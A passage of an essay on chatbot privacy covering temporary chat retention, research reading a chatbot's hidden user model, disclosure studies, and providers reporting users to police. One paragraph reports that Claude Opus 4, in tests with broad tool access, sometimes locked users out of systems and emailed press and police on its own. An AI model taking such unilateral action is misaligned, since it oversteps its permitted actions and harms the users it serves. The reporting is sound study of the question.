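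This episode shows that a deletion deadline is a promise about future conduct, which someone outside the company can override while the text still exists. It does not show that OpenAI lied about deletion, since a company has to obey a court. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists legal obligations among the reasons it may keep a deleted chat for longer than 30 days.

### Protection from whom?

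A temporary mode may make people freer or only make them feel freer, depending on what they fear. A man who shares a laptop with his family gains real protection when a chat stays out of the history. A woman who dreads the chatbot bringing up her symptom when she asks for a recipe next week also gains something. Their relief is justified if those were their only fears.

An employee who asks about burnout in an incognito chat on a company account may get only the feeling of privacy. Account owners on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can export incognito chats, and some ChatGPT Enterprise customers can retrieve temporary chats for 30 days. These modes also do little for people who object to the provider having their words at all. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey that Christakis cites, 45% of Americans thought chatbot companies should never store health-related information.

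On the republican account, these users remain exposed to a power they cannot control, although a short deletion deadline limits it. If Google deletes a chat after 72 hours, nobody can demand that copy a year later. A 30-day deadline gives a reviewer, an employer or a court ten times as long to take an interest in the chat. Temporary modes that keep logs therefore restore some liberty, but less than users will expect if they think "temporary" means "unrecorded".

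Meta's mode is meant to remove the provider's access as well. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* says the model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area on Meta's servers. The model can read and answer questions there, but Meta's engineers, logging systems and commercial services cannot access the conversation. Meta says providers of rival modes can still see the questions and answers. If the system works as described, users are right to feel unobserved by Meta, and Meta would have no saved conversations to keep under a preservation order.

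Ordinary users can't easily check this, and many already don't believe Meta when it denies listening through phone microphones. Some may therefore still feel watched in the mode that protects them most, while users of another assistant may feel at ease in a mode that keeps a copy of their conversations.

Providers that keep no logs also lose a way to detect abuse. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for a group of its most capable models on every platform that offers them, to support its safety work. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an AI system when even the company cannot see what users asked. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice and the conversation then disappears, an investigator may have nothing to examine.

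A provider that decides to keep logs of temporary chats can at least tell users so. An empty chat history looks the same whether the company deletes the text at once or after 30 days, so the provider could state in the chat window how long it keeps a copy and who may read it. Some users would close the window after reading this, but others would ask their question once they learned that the copy lasts only, say, three days.

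## Telling users what a system infers about them

Telling users what a model infers about them while it runs is harder than telling them how long their chats are kept, because the inferences are only patterns in long lists of numbers. Asking the chatbot may not reveal them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's Llama 2 chatbot to guess the gender of invented users from their conversations, and in 88% of cases it replied that it could not make assumptions. But a simple program that read the network's internal activity identified the gender correctly 94% of the time.

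Chen and colleagues used such programs to build TalkTuner, a dashboard that displays a chatbot's model of its user beside the conversation and lets people change it. TalkTuner was a research prototype built on a 2023 language model, so it shows how this kind of disclosure can work but doesn't show what today's assistants infer.

### How TalkTuner reads and changes a user model

The dashboard covers age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Chen and colleagues built the programs that read them in four steps:

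1. They had language models write 13,900 conversations between a chatbot and invented users with a known characteristic, such as being over 64.
2. They fed each conversation to Llama 2 and added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is".
3. They recorded the 5,120 numbers with which a layer of the network represented the end of that sentence.
4. They trained a classifier called a linear probe to tell from these numbers whether the user belonged to a given category.

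A probe multiplies each number (x) by a weight it has learned (w), adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives about 88%. The probes' accuracy on new conversations ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age. The users in these conversations were invented, which probably made the task too easy, because a language model playing an older adult tends to rely on stereotypes. When Chen and colleagues tried the gender probe on Reddit comments by 3,044 real people, its accuracy was 85%.

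The dashboard changes the user model by adding a multiple of similar weights to the network's numbers while the chatbot writes its reply. This pushes the numbers towards or away from "college education", for example. The text of the chat stays the same, so users can correct the user model without typing more personal details into a log.

### A direct flight that disappeared

Chen and colleagues then tested whether these changes affected the chatbot's answers. In one test, a user from Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii in the summer. The chatbot originally suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its model of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said no direct flights were available.

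Airlines do fly direct from Los Angeles to Hawaii, so the altered answer was false. A traveller who believed it might book a longer journey and never learn that the system gave that answer because of a guess about their income. They would not feel watched, since the reply shows no sign of a profile. But the system would have used an inference about them to their disadvantage, which comes close to what Calo calls objective privacy harm.

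The researchers asked 120 questions, 30 for each characteristic, and produced two answers to each using opposite settings, such as male and female. GPT-4 matched the answers to the right settings in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the characteristic. This shows that the patterns influence answers when someone alters them strongly, but not how often the chatbot's own guesses influence answers. The user study gave some signs that they do. A man who hadn't stated his gender got suggestions for dresses while the dashboard displayed "female".

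### Nineteen people try the dashboard

The study had 19 participants, mostly students and researchers. They asked for help with a trip, a party outfit and an exercise plan, using an ordinary chat window, a version with a dashboard that showed the user model, and a version that also let them change the model. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). After one woman mentioned that she owned no dresses, the dashboard showed her as a man with little schooling.

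Five participants called the display uncomfortable, and seven raised privacy concerns, such as the use of their characteristics for targeted advertising. Yet participants rated their desire to see the user model in future at an average of 6.11 out of 7. One explained that if a user model was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

The 6.11 rating is limited evidence about disclosure because participants gave it only after using the version with controls. It doesn't show what they would think of a display they could look at but not change. Participants were also discussing holidays and clothes while thinking aloud for the researchers, so the study could not show whether the display would deter people from asking private questions. One participant said the dashboard made them analyse how they were speaking, which could be useful reflection or the beginning of self-censorship.

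Some of what people learned from the dashboard was both unpleasant and useful. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it made her sad that the settings that worked better didn't match her. When a man planning ten days in the Maldives lowered his socioeconomic status on the dashboard, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Without the dashboard, neither could easily have discovered that the chatbot treated people differently.

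### Accurate profiles and the feeling of being watched

In a larger study, *Google knows me too well!*, Zhang, Strycharz and colleagues (2025, later a chapter of Zhang's dissertation) asked 685 British adults to open their real Google advertising profile, a page that lists the interests and characteristics Google has inferred about them. Only 16% had visited the page before.

Google's guesses about characteristics such as education and home ownership were right only 42% of the time on average. But people who considered their profile more accurate felt more watched. Those who felt more watched also tended to be more cynical and to want to change their settings.

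It would be natural to conclude that people with accurate profiles were more likely to want to change their settings. In fact there was no overall association between the two, because two opposite tendencies cancelled out. In standardised units, where 0 means no association:

- Through feeling watched: 0.31 (from accuracy to feeling watched) × 0.32 (from feeling watched to changing settings) ≈ 0.10
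- Apart from feeling watched: −0.11

The sum is close to zero, and a separate estimate of the overall association gave 0.01. Among people who felt equally watched, those who thought their profile was accurate were less inclined to change anything. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these people may trust Google to give them useful personalisation. This fits the TalkTuner study, in which ten of 19 participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its user model. An accurate guess can therefore make someone both feel watched and trust the system more.

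The survey can't show that looking at a profile alarmed anyone, because every participant looked at one. People who already felt watched by Google may have been more willing to believe that it knew them well. The survey also left out people who had turned off personalised advertising, about a quarter of those who otherwise qualified. A third of those excluded had visited the profile page before, twice the share among participants. Some may have turned personalisation off because they disliked what they saw. If so, the survey missed the people who reacted most strongly.

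Zhang and colleagues warn that an inaccurate profile may give people a false sense of security, even though the company is collecting just as much data. A chatbot's wrong guess can also do harm by making its advice worse, as it did for the man who got suggestions for dresses, even though he might have been relieved that its picture of him was so inaccurate.

### Three experiments with notices

To find out what disclosure causes, researchers have to vary what people learn. Festic and colleagues list three experiments that did this. Stoycheff (2023) varied the wording of a website's privacy policy. Stubenvoll and Binder taught people about online privacy (*Is knowledge power?*, 2024), and Strycharz and Segijn compared ways of collecting data for advertisements (*Ethical side-effect of dataveillance in advertising*, 2024).

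| Experiment | Participants | What they learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoycheff | 540 Americans | That a website used cookies, or that it moderated content | Both caused negative feelings, but only cookies had a chilling effect |
| Stubenvoll and Binder | 500 Austrian students, mostly women | Facts about data collection, or ways to protect themselves | No significant effect on behaviour, and fewer chilling effects over time among those taught facts |
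| *Ethical side-effect of dataveillance in advertising* | 536 people in the United States and the Netherlands | How advertisers collect data, by online profiling or by watermarking | Chilling effects mostly from watermarking, and more often in the United States |

In Stoycheff's study of political expression, some versions of the policy added that the cookies or moderation served national security. This justification reduced some of the fear but not the chilling effect. A provider that explains its reasons well may therefore reassure users without making them act more freely.

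The Austrian result is more encouraging. Festic and colleagues interpret it as showing that teaching people about data collection does not cause chilling effects. That may be slightly too strong, since an experiment with 500 people could miss an effect as small as that of the Swiss reminders. But the students who learned facts reported fewer chilling effects over time, and one would expect more if knowledge frightened people.

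In the remaining experiment, the results depended heavily on which practice people heard about. In advertising, watermarking usually means hiding a signal in a broadcast's sound so that a nearby phone can detect what is on television. People are used to websites building profiles of them, but may be less prepared for a phone that picks up sound in their living room. A notice about watermarking could therefore alarm them more than an equally honest notice about profiling.

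In a survey for *Chilling Effects as a Result of Corporate Surveillance in Digital Communication* (2024), Strycharz and Segijn told 148 Americans and 156 Dutch people that companies sometimes show an advertisement on someone's phone and television at the same time. The Americans were more inclined to change their habits, while the Dutch were more inclined to watch more television. They suggest that European privacy law may make people feel protected, perhaps more than it should. But the Americans were 34 years old on average and the Dutch 47, and the two groups came from different survey panels, so the law may not be the reason for the difference.

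The three experiments differ in their participants, messages and measures, so no single difference explains why their results disagree. One plausible reason is that a cookie notice tells people the website they are visiting is tracking them, whereas a lesson describes data collection in general and gives them time to put it in perspective.

### Why one notice can calm some people and alarm others

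The effect of a notice should also depend on what people believed before they read it. Suppose a provider truthfully tells users that its model estimates their age and education from how they write, and that no employee reads their chats. A user who had imagined an employee reading along will probably relax, while one who thought the chatbot knew only what she had told it may be alarmed. Someone who already believed all of this learns nothing. If as many users are alarmed as relieved, the average effect could be close to zero even though the notice affected most people who read it.

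Many people already believe that companies collect a lot of data about them. Boerman, Strycharz and Smit (2023), in *How Can We Increase Privacy Protection Behavior?*, warned some Dutch adults about risks such as sensitive profiles and personalised prices. The warned group scored 6.15 out of 7 for believing that companies collect, use and share their data, not significantly higher than the 6.04 scored by those who got no warning. A general warning can hardly strengthen a belief that is already so strong. A specific revelation has more room to surprise people, and eight of the 19 TalkTuner participants were surprised that the chatbot had a user model or that it was so accurate.

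Disclosure is therefore most likely to inform people without alarming them when the truth is milder than they feared. It is most likely to alarm them when the system infers more than they expected. A disclosure can also alarm people and still give them useful information. The traveller to Hawaii, for example, might be hurt to learn that the chatbot was treating them as poor, but would then know to check elsewhere for direct flights.

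### Notice alone and notice with control

Boerman and colleagues tested more directly than the TalkTuner study did whether giving people a way to change a practice has a different effect from only telling them about it. In November 2020 they randomly assigned 1,000 people to eight groups, which got different combinations of the warning, practical training and a message meant to counter weariness with privacy issues. The training showed step by step how to opt out of personalised advertising, refuse unnecessary cookies and install a tool that blocks trackers. The table shows how often people in four of the groups said they took steps to block tracking, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (always).

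| Group | Before | Two weeks later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither warning nor training | 2.08 | 2.13 | 2.24 |
| Warning only | 2.41 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Training only | 2.10 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Warning and training | 2.03 | 2.52 | 2.24 |

The warning made people more inclined to block tracking right after they read it, but they did not report blocking much more later. The training increased people's confidence and the blocking they reported across all the groups that got it, and the increase was still there two months later. These are self-reports, and only 465 people remained by the end, so the figures for single groups are imprecise. Boerman and colleagues deliberately left out one kind of self-protection, withholding information. Their experiment is good evidence that people protect themselves more when they know how, but it can't show whether they then feel freer to search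 or ask.

Controls can also do less than users assume. TalkTuner's controls change the chatbot's replies, but they override the network's guess about the user without preventing it. They don't delete the conversation, so a provider with the log can still recover the original guess. Using the controls can be unpleasant too. One participant pointed out that a poor user would have to mark their own status as low.

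Controls could also make people careless. Strycharz and Segijn cite earlier research in which people shared more data when they had visible controls over it, a pattern known as the control paradox. If the controls limit what a provider can do, sharing more may be reasonable and may increase perceived liberty. But a user who can adjust only the chatbot's guesses may confide more in a provider that still keeps everything it did before.

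Many people will not use the controls. In the first of two experiments on cookie notices in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021), most of the 228 participants agreed to every request. Design can help to some extent. *Okay, whatever* (Habib, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 cookie notices on a mock shopping site. The best design overall put the options in the notice itself and kept a button on the page so that people could change their decision later. An assistant could do the same with its user model, whereas ChatGPT's users have to look for the memory summary and will find only part of what is stored. But a button that is always visible also reminds people that the system is modelling them, which might prolong the feeling of being watched.

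An experiment could separate the effect of displaying the user model from the effect of adding controls. Researchers would give one group an ordinary assistant, a second group an assistant that displays its user model, and a third group the same display with controls. Participants would choose their own questions for several weeks. If the group with controls asked more sensitive questions than the group with only the display, the difference would be due to the controls. If it also asked more than the group with the ordinary assistant, then people would have felt freer to ask such questions when they could see and control the model than when they didn't know about it.

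### Is it kinder to say nothing?

A provider that keeps its system's inferences from users prevents only the discomfort that five TalkTuner participants felt when they saw the display. The traveller would still get a false answer about flights, and the woman would still get worse answers than a man, and neither would know there was anything to object to.

Not telling users what a system infers about them may, like the manager's false notice about the hidden camera, spare their feelings only until they find out. Meanwhile, they are still suspicious, as the Dutch scores show, and without an explanation some will imagine something worse than the truth.

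The objection is stronger against showing every user every guess all the time. One TalkTuner participant pointed out that a man whose friends mock him as feminine could be hurt if a chatbot also classed him as female. Displaying a guess about someone's health or sexuality could also reveal that guess to anyone who can see the screen. A provider could tell all users that the system makes such guesses, keep the details one click away, and prominently show only the guesses that changed an answer. To find those guesses, the provider could run the same question again with the guess altered and compare the replies, as the Hawaii test suggests. If a guess seems too hurtful or risky to show to the person it describes, that is also a reason to stop the model from using it.

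## Chat providers that report users to the police

A chat provider may tell the police if it infers from a conversation that a user is about to hurt someone. This monitoring is real, unlike a dummy camera or an imaginary microphone, and it could save lives. But software has to scan many harmless conversations to find a few dangerous users, and people who learn this may stop mentioning violent or desperate thoughts.

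### From a flagged chat to a police report

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement of 26 August about users in crisis, describes how a ChatGPT conversation can reach the police:

1. OpenAI detects a user who seems to be planning to harm others.
2. It sends the conversation to a small team trained on its usage policies.
3. The team reads it and may act, for example by banning the account.
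4. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer the case to the police.

When people talked about harming themselves, ChatGPT directed them to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. OpenAI did not refer them to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Privacy alone can't justify treating the two cases differently, since a chat about killing a neighbour is just as private. A better reason is that the neighbour is in danger and has no say in the matter.

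The statement left out much that a worried user would want to know. The German news site heise online asked whether OpenAI scans every chat, including those of paying users who have opted out of training, but was still waiting for an answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*.

Many readers were angry, and Al-Sibai collected their reactions in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, for the news site Futurism. Some feared that armed police would make a mental health crisis worse. A public defender pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes. Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would stop someone from typing threats under another person's name to get that person's home raided. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, thought the policy was a predictable response to lawsuits blaming OpenAI for what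 unwell users did.

One developer cited the Snowden disclosures and wrote that it was not paranoid to think ChatGPT was forwarding "interesting" content to the US government. OpenAI had announced something much narrower, but the developer took this apparently honest disclosure as support for a larger suspicion. A collection of angry posts can't show how common such suspicions were or whether they led anyone to type less.

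### Tumbler Ridge

These critics worried that OpenAI would report too much, but it had already decided not to report a user who later committed a mass killing. On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people, five of them schoolchildren, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Authorities say the attacker had spent months using ChatGPT to plot the attack, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

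O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI's software flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered telling the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the law firm Edelson, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, and that some wanted to contact the Canadian police but the company's leaders decided against it.

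The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police, and that it would report the first account if it discovered that account today.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, gives a fuller account of the new policy:

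| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A small trained team | Trained reviewers, with a deeper investigation of a limited number of cases |
| Threshold for telling the police | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user never mentions a target, means or time |
| What OpenAI does above the threshold | "May refer" the case | "We notify law enforcement" |
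| Self-harm | No referral to the police | Crisis resources, possible alerts to a teenager's parents, and a planned feature to alert an adult's chosen contact |

The April statement describes police referral only for harm to others, but it doesn't repeat the earlier assurance about self-harm. A suicidal user who reads both can't be sure the assurance still holds.

The Tumbler Ridge attack is a powerful argument for reporting more users to the police, but hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. The public has heard about the one flagged user who killed people, but not about the other flagged users. A report in June 2025 also might not have prevented the attack the following February.

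### Joking, writing a diary and calling the police

Anthropic also reports users to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two cases. In one, in August 2026, a man allegedly told Claude that he had bought a rifle and meant to kill Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic banned him and reported him to the San Francisco police. He later said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

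Six weeks later, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office and, the next night, that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026) also reports that deputies arrested her at home. She faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a report that this was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

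If the woman was telling the truth about the diary, she was wrong about who could read it. The police still had good reason to check, because someone planning an attack could give the same explanation.

An earlier controversy was about a model that might contact the authorities itself. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when testers gave Claude Opus 4 control of a computer and told it to act boldly, it sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the press and police about apparent wrongdoing. After Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, mentioned this on X, many people thought it was a feature that would report customers. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour had appeared only in tests with unusually free access to tools and unusual instructions.

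Asking the chatbot who reports users doesn't help much. Brinsa describes a study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, published in November 2026, in which two later Claude models answered that they had no way to report a conversation. One added that police involvement would typically require a court order or similar legal process, though companies sometimes report voluntarily. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 answered that human moderators review threats of violence in real time, but the terms for a preview of ERNIE allow the company to review chats without requiring it to. Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company disclose data when it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. Brinsa objects that Anthropic doesn't publish who makes that decision or what threshold they apply.

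### Should the law require a report?

In September 2026, British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI in a California court. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts 38 Tumbler Ridge cases against the company in that court. The province wants OpenAI to cover costs including policing, health care and a new school. The suit's first claim relies on *Tarasoff* (1976). In that case, California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. No court has yet applied this duty to an AI company.

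The comparison with therapists is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant, while an OpenAI reviewer only reads a stranger's chat. But the province argues that because OpenAI chose to look for threats, it had to do so carefully. That argument could discourage companies from looking for threats, since a company that never looked would be less liable.

Canada's Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would make providers publish any criteria they use for notifying the police and how many notifications they make, according to *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026). The government has so far decided against a duty to report, but a later review would consider adding one. Geist, a law professor, supports this approach. In a March article, Geist (2026) recalled warnings that an earlier Canadian proposal would encourage over-reporting by making platforms monitor users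 and report them quickly.

The bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, and to direct them to a crisis service. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that the service must put the user in touch with a person. Someone in danger could then get help without a report to the police, although software would still have to recognise what they had said.

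In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues, contrary to the province, that vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to report more chats even without an explicit duty to report. That seems plausible, since a company risks little under the bill by reporting too many people but may face a fine and a lawsuit if it misses an attacker.

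The bill was still before a parliamentary committee on 5 December 2026, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). In the United States, 21 prosecutors asked AI companies on 3 December to have humans review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They complained that OpenAI had no mandatory policy of alerting the police, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). In its April statement, OpenAI committed to notifying the police of imminent and credible risks, but OpenAI decides which risks qualify.

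### When the police come to the provider

The police can also request chat data on their own initiative. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported the first known federal search warrant seeking a ChatGPT user's data. Pfefferkorn explains in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that an undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of websites hosting child abuse material, who quoted some of his ChatGPT prompts and the replies. The government asked OpenAI who had typed two of these prompts, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data.

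Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited to one suspect, but worries about broader ones. Police have already made Google identify everyone who searched for a particular phrase, and a similar warrant for ChatGPT could expose people who asked about abortion or a protest. After receiving many warrants for Android users' location history, Google eventually stopped storing it, which protects users even from a valid warrant.

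OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. It had roughly 800 million users by the time of the warrant, so the chance that any one of them would be the subject of a request was tiny. A civil court order can affect far more people at once, as the preservation order in the *New York Times* case did.

Courts have also begun to decide whether a person's chats about a legal dispute are privileged, meaning that the other side can't demand them, but two early rulings leave ordinary users with no simple rule about what they can safely ask. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that a fraud defendant could not withhold material he had prepared with Claude. Claude was not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to government authorities, so the defendant could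 not reasonably expect confidentiality. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that a woman representing herself could withhold her ChatGPT material because it was preparation for litigation.

### Does uncertainty make people hold back?

Christakis blames both self-censorship and over-sharing on users' uncertainty about what happens to their chats. Providers' data practices give users reason to be uncertain. All five services in the comparison (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) trained on consumer chats by default. With at least two of them, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down could override a user's opt-out from training for that entire conversation. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT that could draw on past chats and stored memories.

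Christakis offers better evidence that people reveal too much than that they censor themselves. The executive summary states both harms without citing a study. The introduction cites research in which people confided in chatbots at least as readily as in humans, and a study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. The Swiss experiment on reminders indirectly supports the claim about self-censorship, as does the UK study in which chatbot users said they limited what they revealed. Neither study tested what people do when they learn that a provider may call the police.

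Christakis recommends that providers tell users, where feasible, when they send one of their conversations for human review. Most users would get no notice and so learn that nobody had read their conversations. An immediate notice could warn someone planning an attack, so the provider could wait until reviewers had dismissed the case or the police had finished with it.

### Lives on both sides

Reporting protects potential victims who have no other protection. They don't know about the chat and can't change the settings, and a crisis line helps only if the user calls it. Attacks are rare, but each can kill many people. A police visit may also help the user if it interrupts a plan before anyone gets hurt.

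Many of the people most likely to stay silent are not dangerous. A new mother may have horrifying thoughts about her baby that she would never act on. A man may fantasise about killing the partner who beats him. Both could benefit from talking but have reason to fear that a stranger would misread them. Someone who is close to violence may also fall silent, and then neither the chatbot nor the police can do anything.

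Because attackers are so rare, the exact threshold for reporting matters a great deal. In an invented example, 800 of a service's 800 million users are planning violence. The software flags 90% of them and one in 10,000 of everyone else. Under a strict rule, reviewers report half of the dangerous users they see and one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. Under a flexible rule, they report 90% of the dangerous users and one in 100 of the harmless ones.

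| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 800 | About 800 million |
| Flagged by the software | 720 | 80,000 |
| Reported under the strict rule | 360 | 80 |
| Reported under the flexible rule | 648 | 800 |

The flexible rule catches 288 more dangerous users, but more than half of its reports are now mistaken. A harmless user's chance of a police visit is still only one in a million, so most people who fear one are overestimating the risk. The fear that a stranger will read their chat is more realistic, since this happens to one in 10,000.

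Suppose that one in ten of the 288 extra reports prevents a death, saving about 29 lives, and that the flexible rule makes 100,000 people in distress keep quiet. If talking to the chatbot would have saved one in 3,000 of them, their silence leads to about 33 deaths and the rule does more harm than good. If it would have saved one in 4,000, their silence leads to 25 deaths and the rule is worth having. Nobody knows the real figures well enough to say which rate is closer to the truth.

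Publishing a precise threshold for reporting users to the police would reassure people whose chats fall well below it, but attackers would also learn what to avoid typing. OpenAI's flexible criteria are harder to evade, but they also mean harmless users can't easily tell what is safe to say. This kind of uncertainty worried Germany's Constitutional Court.

### Data that would settle the balance

Providers could publish how many chats their software flags, how many a person reads and how many they report to the police. Canada's bill would require only the number reported to the police. Police forces would have to publish what they found, since a report could lead to an arrest for an angry remark or uncover a weapon and a plan. Researchers would also need to know what happened with flagged users who were not reported, or they could not estimate how many attacks a lower threshold for reporting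 would catch.

The number of people who stay silent is harder to measure. Providers could count conversations about suicidal or violent thoughts before and after the August 2025 statement and the Tumbler Ridge news, and compare them with conversations about a neutral topic such as back pain. This would be an interrupted time series like the one for Wikipedia, with similar weaknesses. News of a shooting may make people talk more about violence, and a change in the detection software could be mistaken for a change in what users say.

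An experiment that showed some users a clear notice about police referral would give a more reliable answer, but it might frighten someone in a crisis into silence. It would be safer to ask people who have been through such a crisis what they would have typed after reading each version of the notice, though they may not predict their own behaviour well. Researchers should also ask where these people would have turned instead, because leaving the chat may help someone who then calls a friend but may be fatal for someone who tells nobody.

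## Rules that limit what an assistant does with what it knows

Restraint can change what a provider knows about its users, whereas telling them when it may call the police does not. A provider can stop an assistant from inferring something about a user, storing it, using it in later replies, or mentioning it. An assistant could avoid mentioning something while still inferring, storing and using it, so a promise of restraint means little unless the provider specifies which limit it means.

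### One dinner and four limits

Suppose a man tells an assistant in March that he is recovering from an eating disorder, because he wants advice on eating out with friends. In September he asks the same assistant for a light dinner recipe.

| Limit | What the assistant does in September | What the provider may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| No inferring | It doesn't guess from the word "light" that he is restricting his food again | Everything he wrote in March |
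| No storing | It treats him like a new user, because nothing carried over | The log of the March chat |
| No using | It gives him the recipe anyone would get, although a note about the disorder exists | The note and the log |
| No mentioning | It leaves out the calorie counts because of the note, but doesn't explain why | The note, the log and any guess about his present health |

A ban on inference does little to protect this man, because he named the disorder himself. It matters more for someone who never names an illness but asks how to get out of family lunches and how many calories are in chewing gum. Such a ban is the hardest limit to enforce. TalkTuner displayed patterns that form while a network reads the text, and training a model not to state a conclusion doesn't stop them from forming. A provider can more easily keep the conclusion out of memory and the reply.

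If the assistant only avoids mentioning the disorder, the man sees an ordinary recipe and feels unobserved, while the note still affects which meals he is offered. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" works roughly like this, since it leaves the source in place. A user who selects it could easily believe the information has been deleted.

Using the note may protect him, though. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may be better off without a calorie count beside every dish, or without praise for choosing the smallest one. But the same adjustment could be wrong for him if he recovered years ago or is following a dietitian's plan that requires the numbers. If the assistant never mentions the note, he can't correct it.

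As a compromise, an assistant can store an instruction instead of a diagnosis. "Leave out calorie counts unless asked" gives the user most of the protection that a stored diagnosis would, and reveals less to anyone who reads it. The user can also see what the instruction does and switch it off.

### What the companies' own rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its main privacy rule covers requests for private information about people. For example, if a user asks for the personal phone number of Toronto's mayor, the assistant should refuse, though it may give the office number. The rule doesn't limit what the assistant remembers about the user.

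Other rules in the document come closer to limiting how the assistant shares and uses personal information. The assistant should treat a user's private content as confidential by default. Before sending it to an outside party, the assistant should consider whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether sending it fits the request. Under a fairness rule, the assistant should also ignore irrelevant personal details and, for instance, give the same proof the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. That rule would presumably also forbid hiding direct flights from a traveller the model assumes is poor.

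The document sometimes requires the assistant to make sensitive inferences. In one example, a user who has lost his job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope. The assistant should recognise a possible suicide risk, although the user hasn't mentioned suicide. OpenAI therefore could not ban all inferences about health without giving up this protection.

Under the *Model Spec*, the assistant should also be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. An assistant that quietly altered the man's recipes for months because of one conversation would arguably fall short of this standard of honesty.

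None of these rules mentions a user's feeling of being watched. A loose reading of the duty to be forthright could cover it, but that duty calls for telling the user more, not for inferring or storing less. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what the assistant can do, not privacy.

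Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is a long statement of the values it wants its model to have, which it also uses in training. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) lists privacy among the constitution's ethical standards, along with protection from harm and access to information. All three apply to the recipe, but they don't all favor the same response. A general commitment to privacy also doesn't settle whether people's unease counts against a practice when nobody misuses the data.

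Providers' memory policies are more concrete. ChatGPT offers a project-only memory, which keeps what a user writes in one project from reaching chats outside it. In its product for healthcare organisations, OpenAI turns the newer memory system off by default and tells staff who use that system not to enter patients' health information. Someone who types a diagnosis into ChatGPT at home gets only a warning that sensitive information can appear in memory. The "Don't mention this again" option comes closest of these controls to addressing unease as a problem in itself, since it mainly changes what the user notices.

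### A promise about health details

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) stated that OpenAI was trying to steer ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users explicitly asked it to remember them. It didn't guarantee that this effort would succeed.

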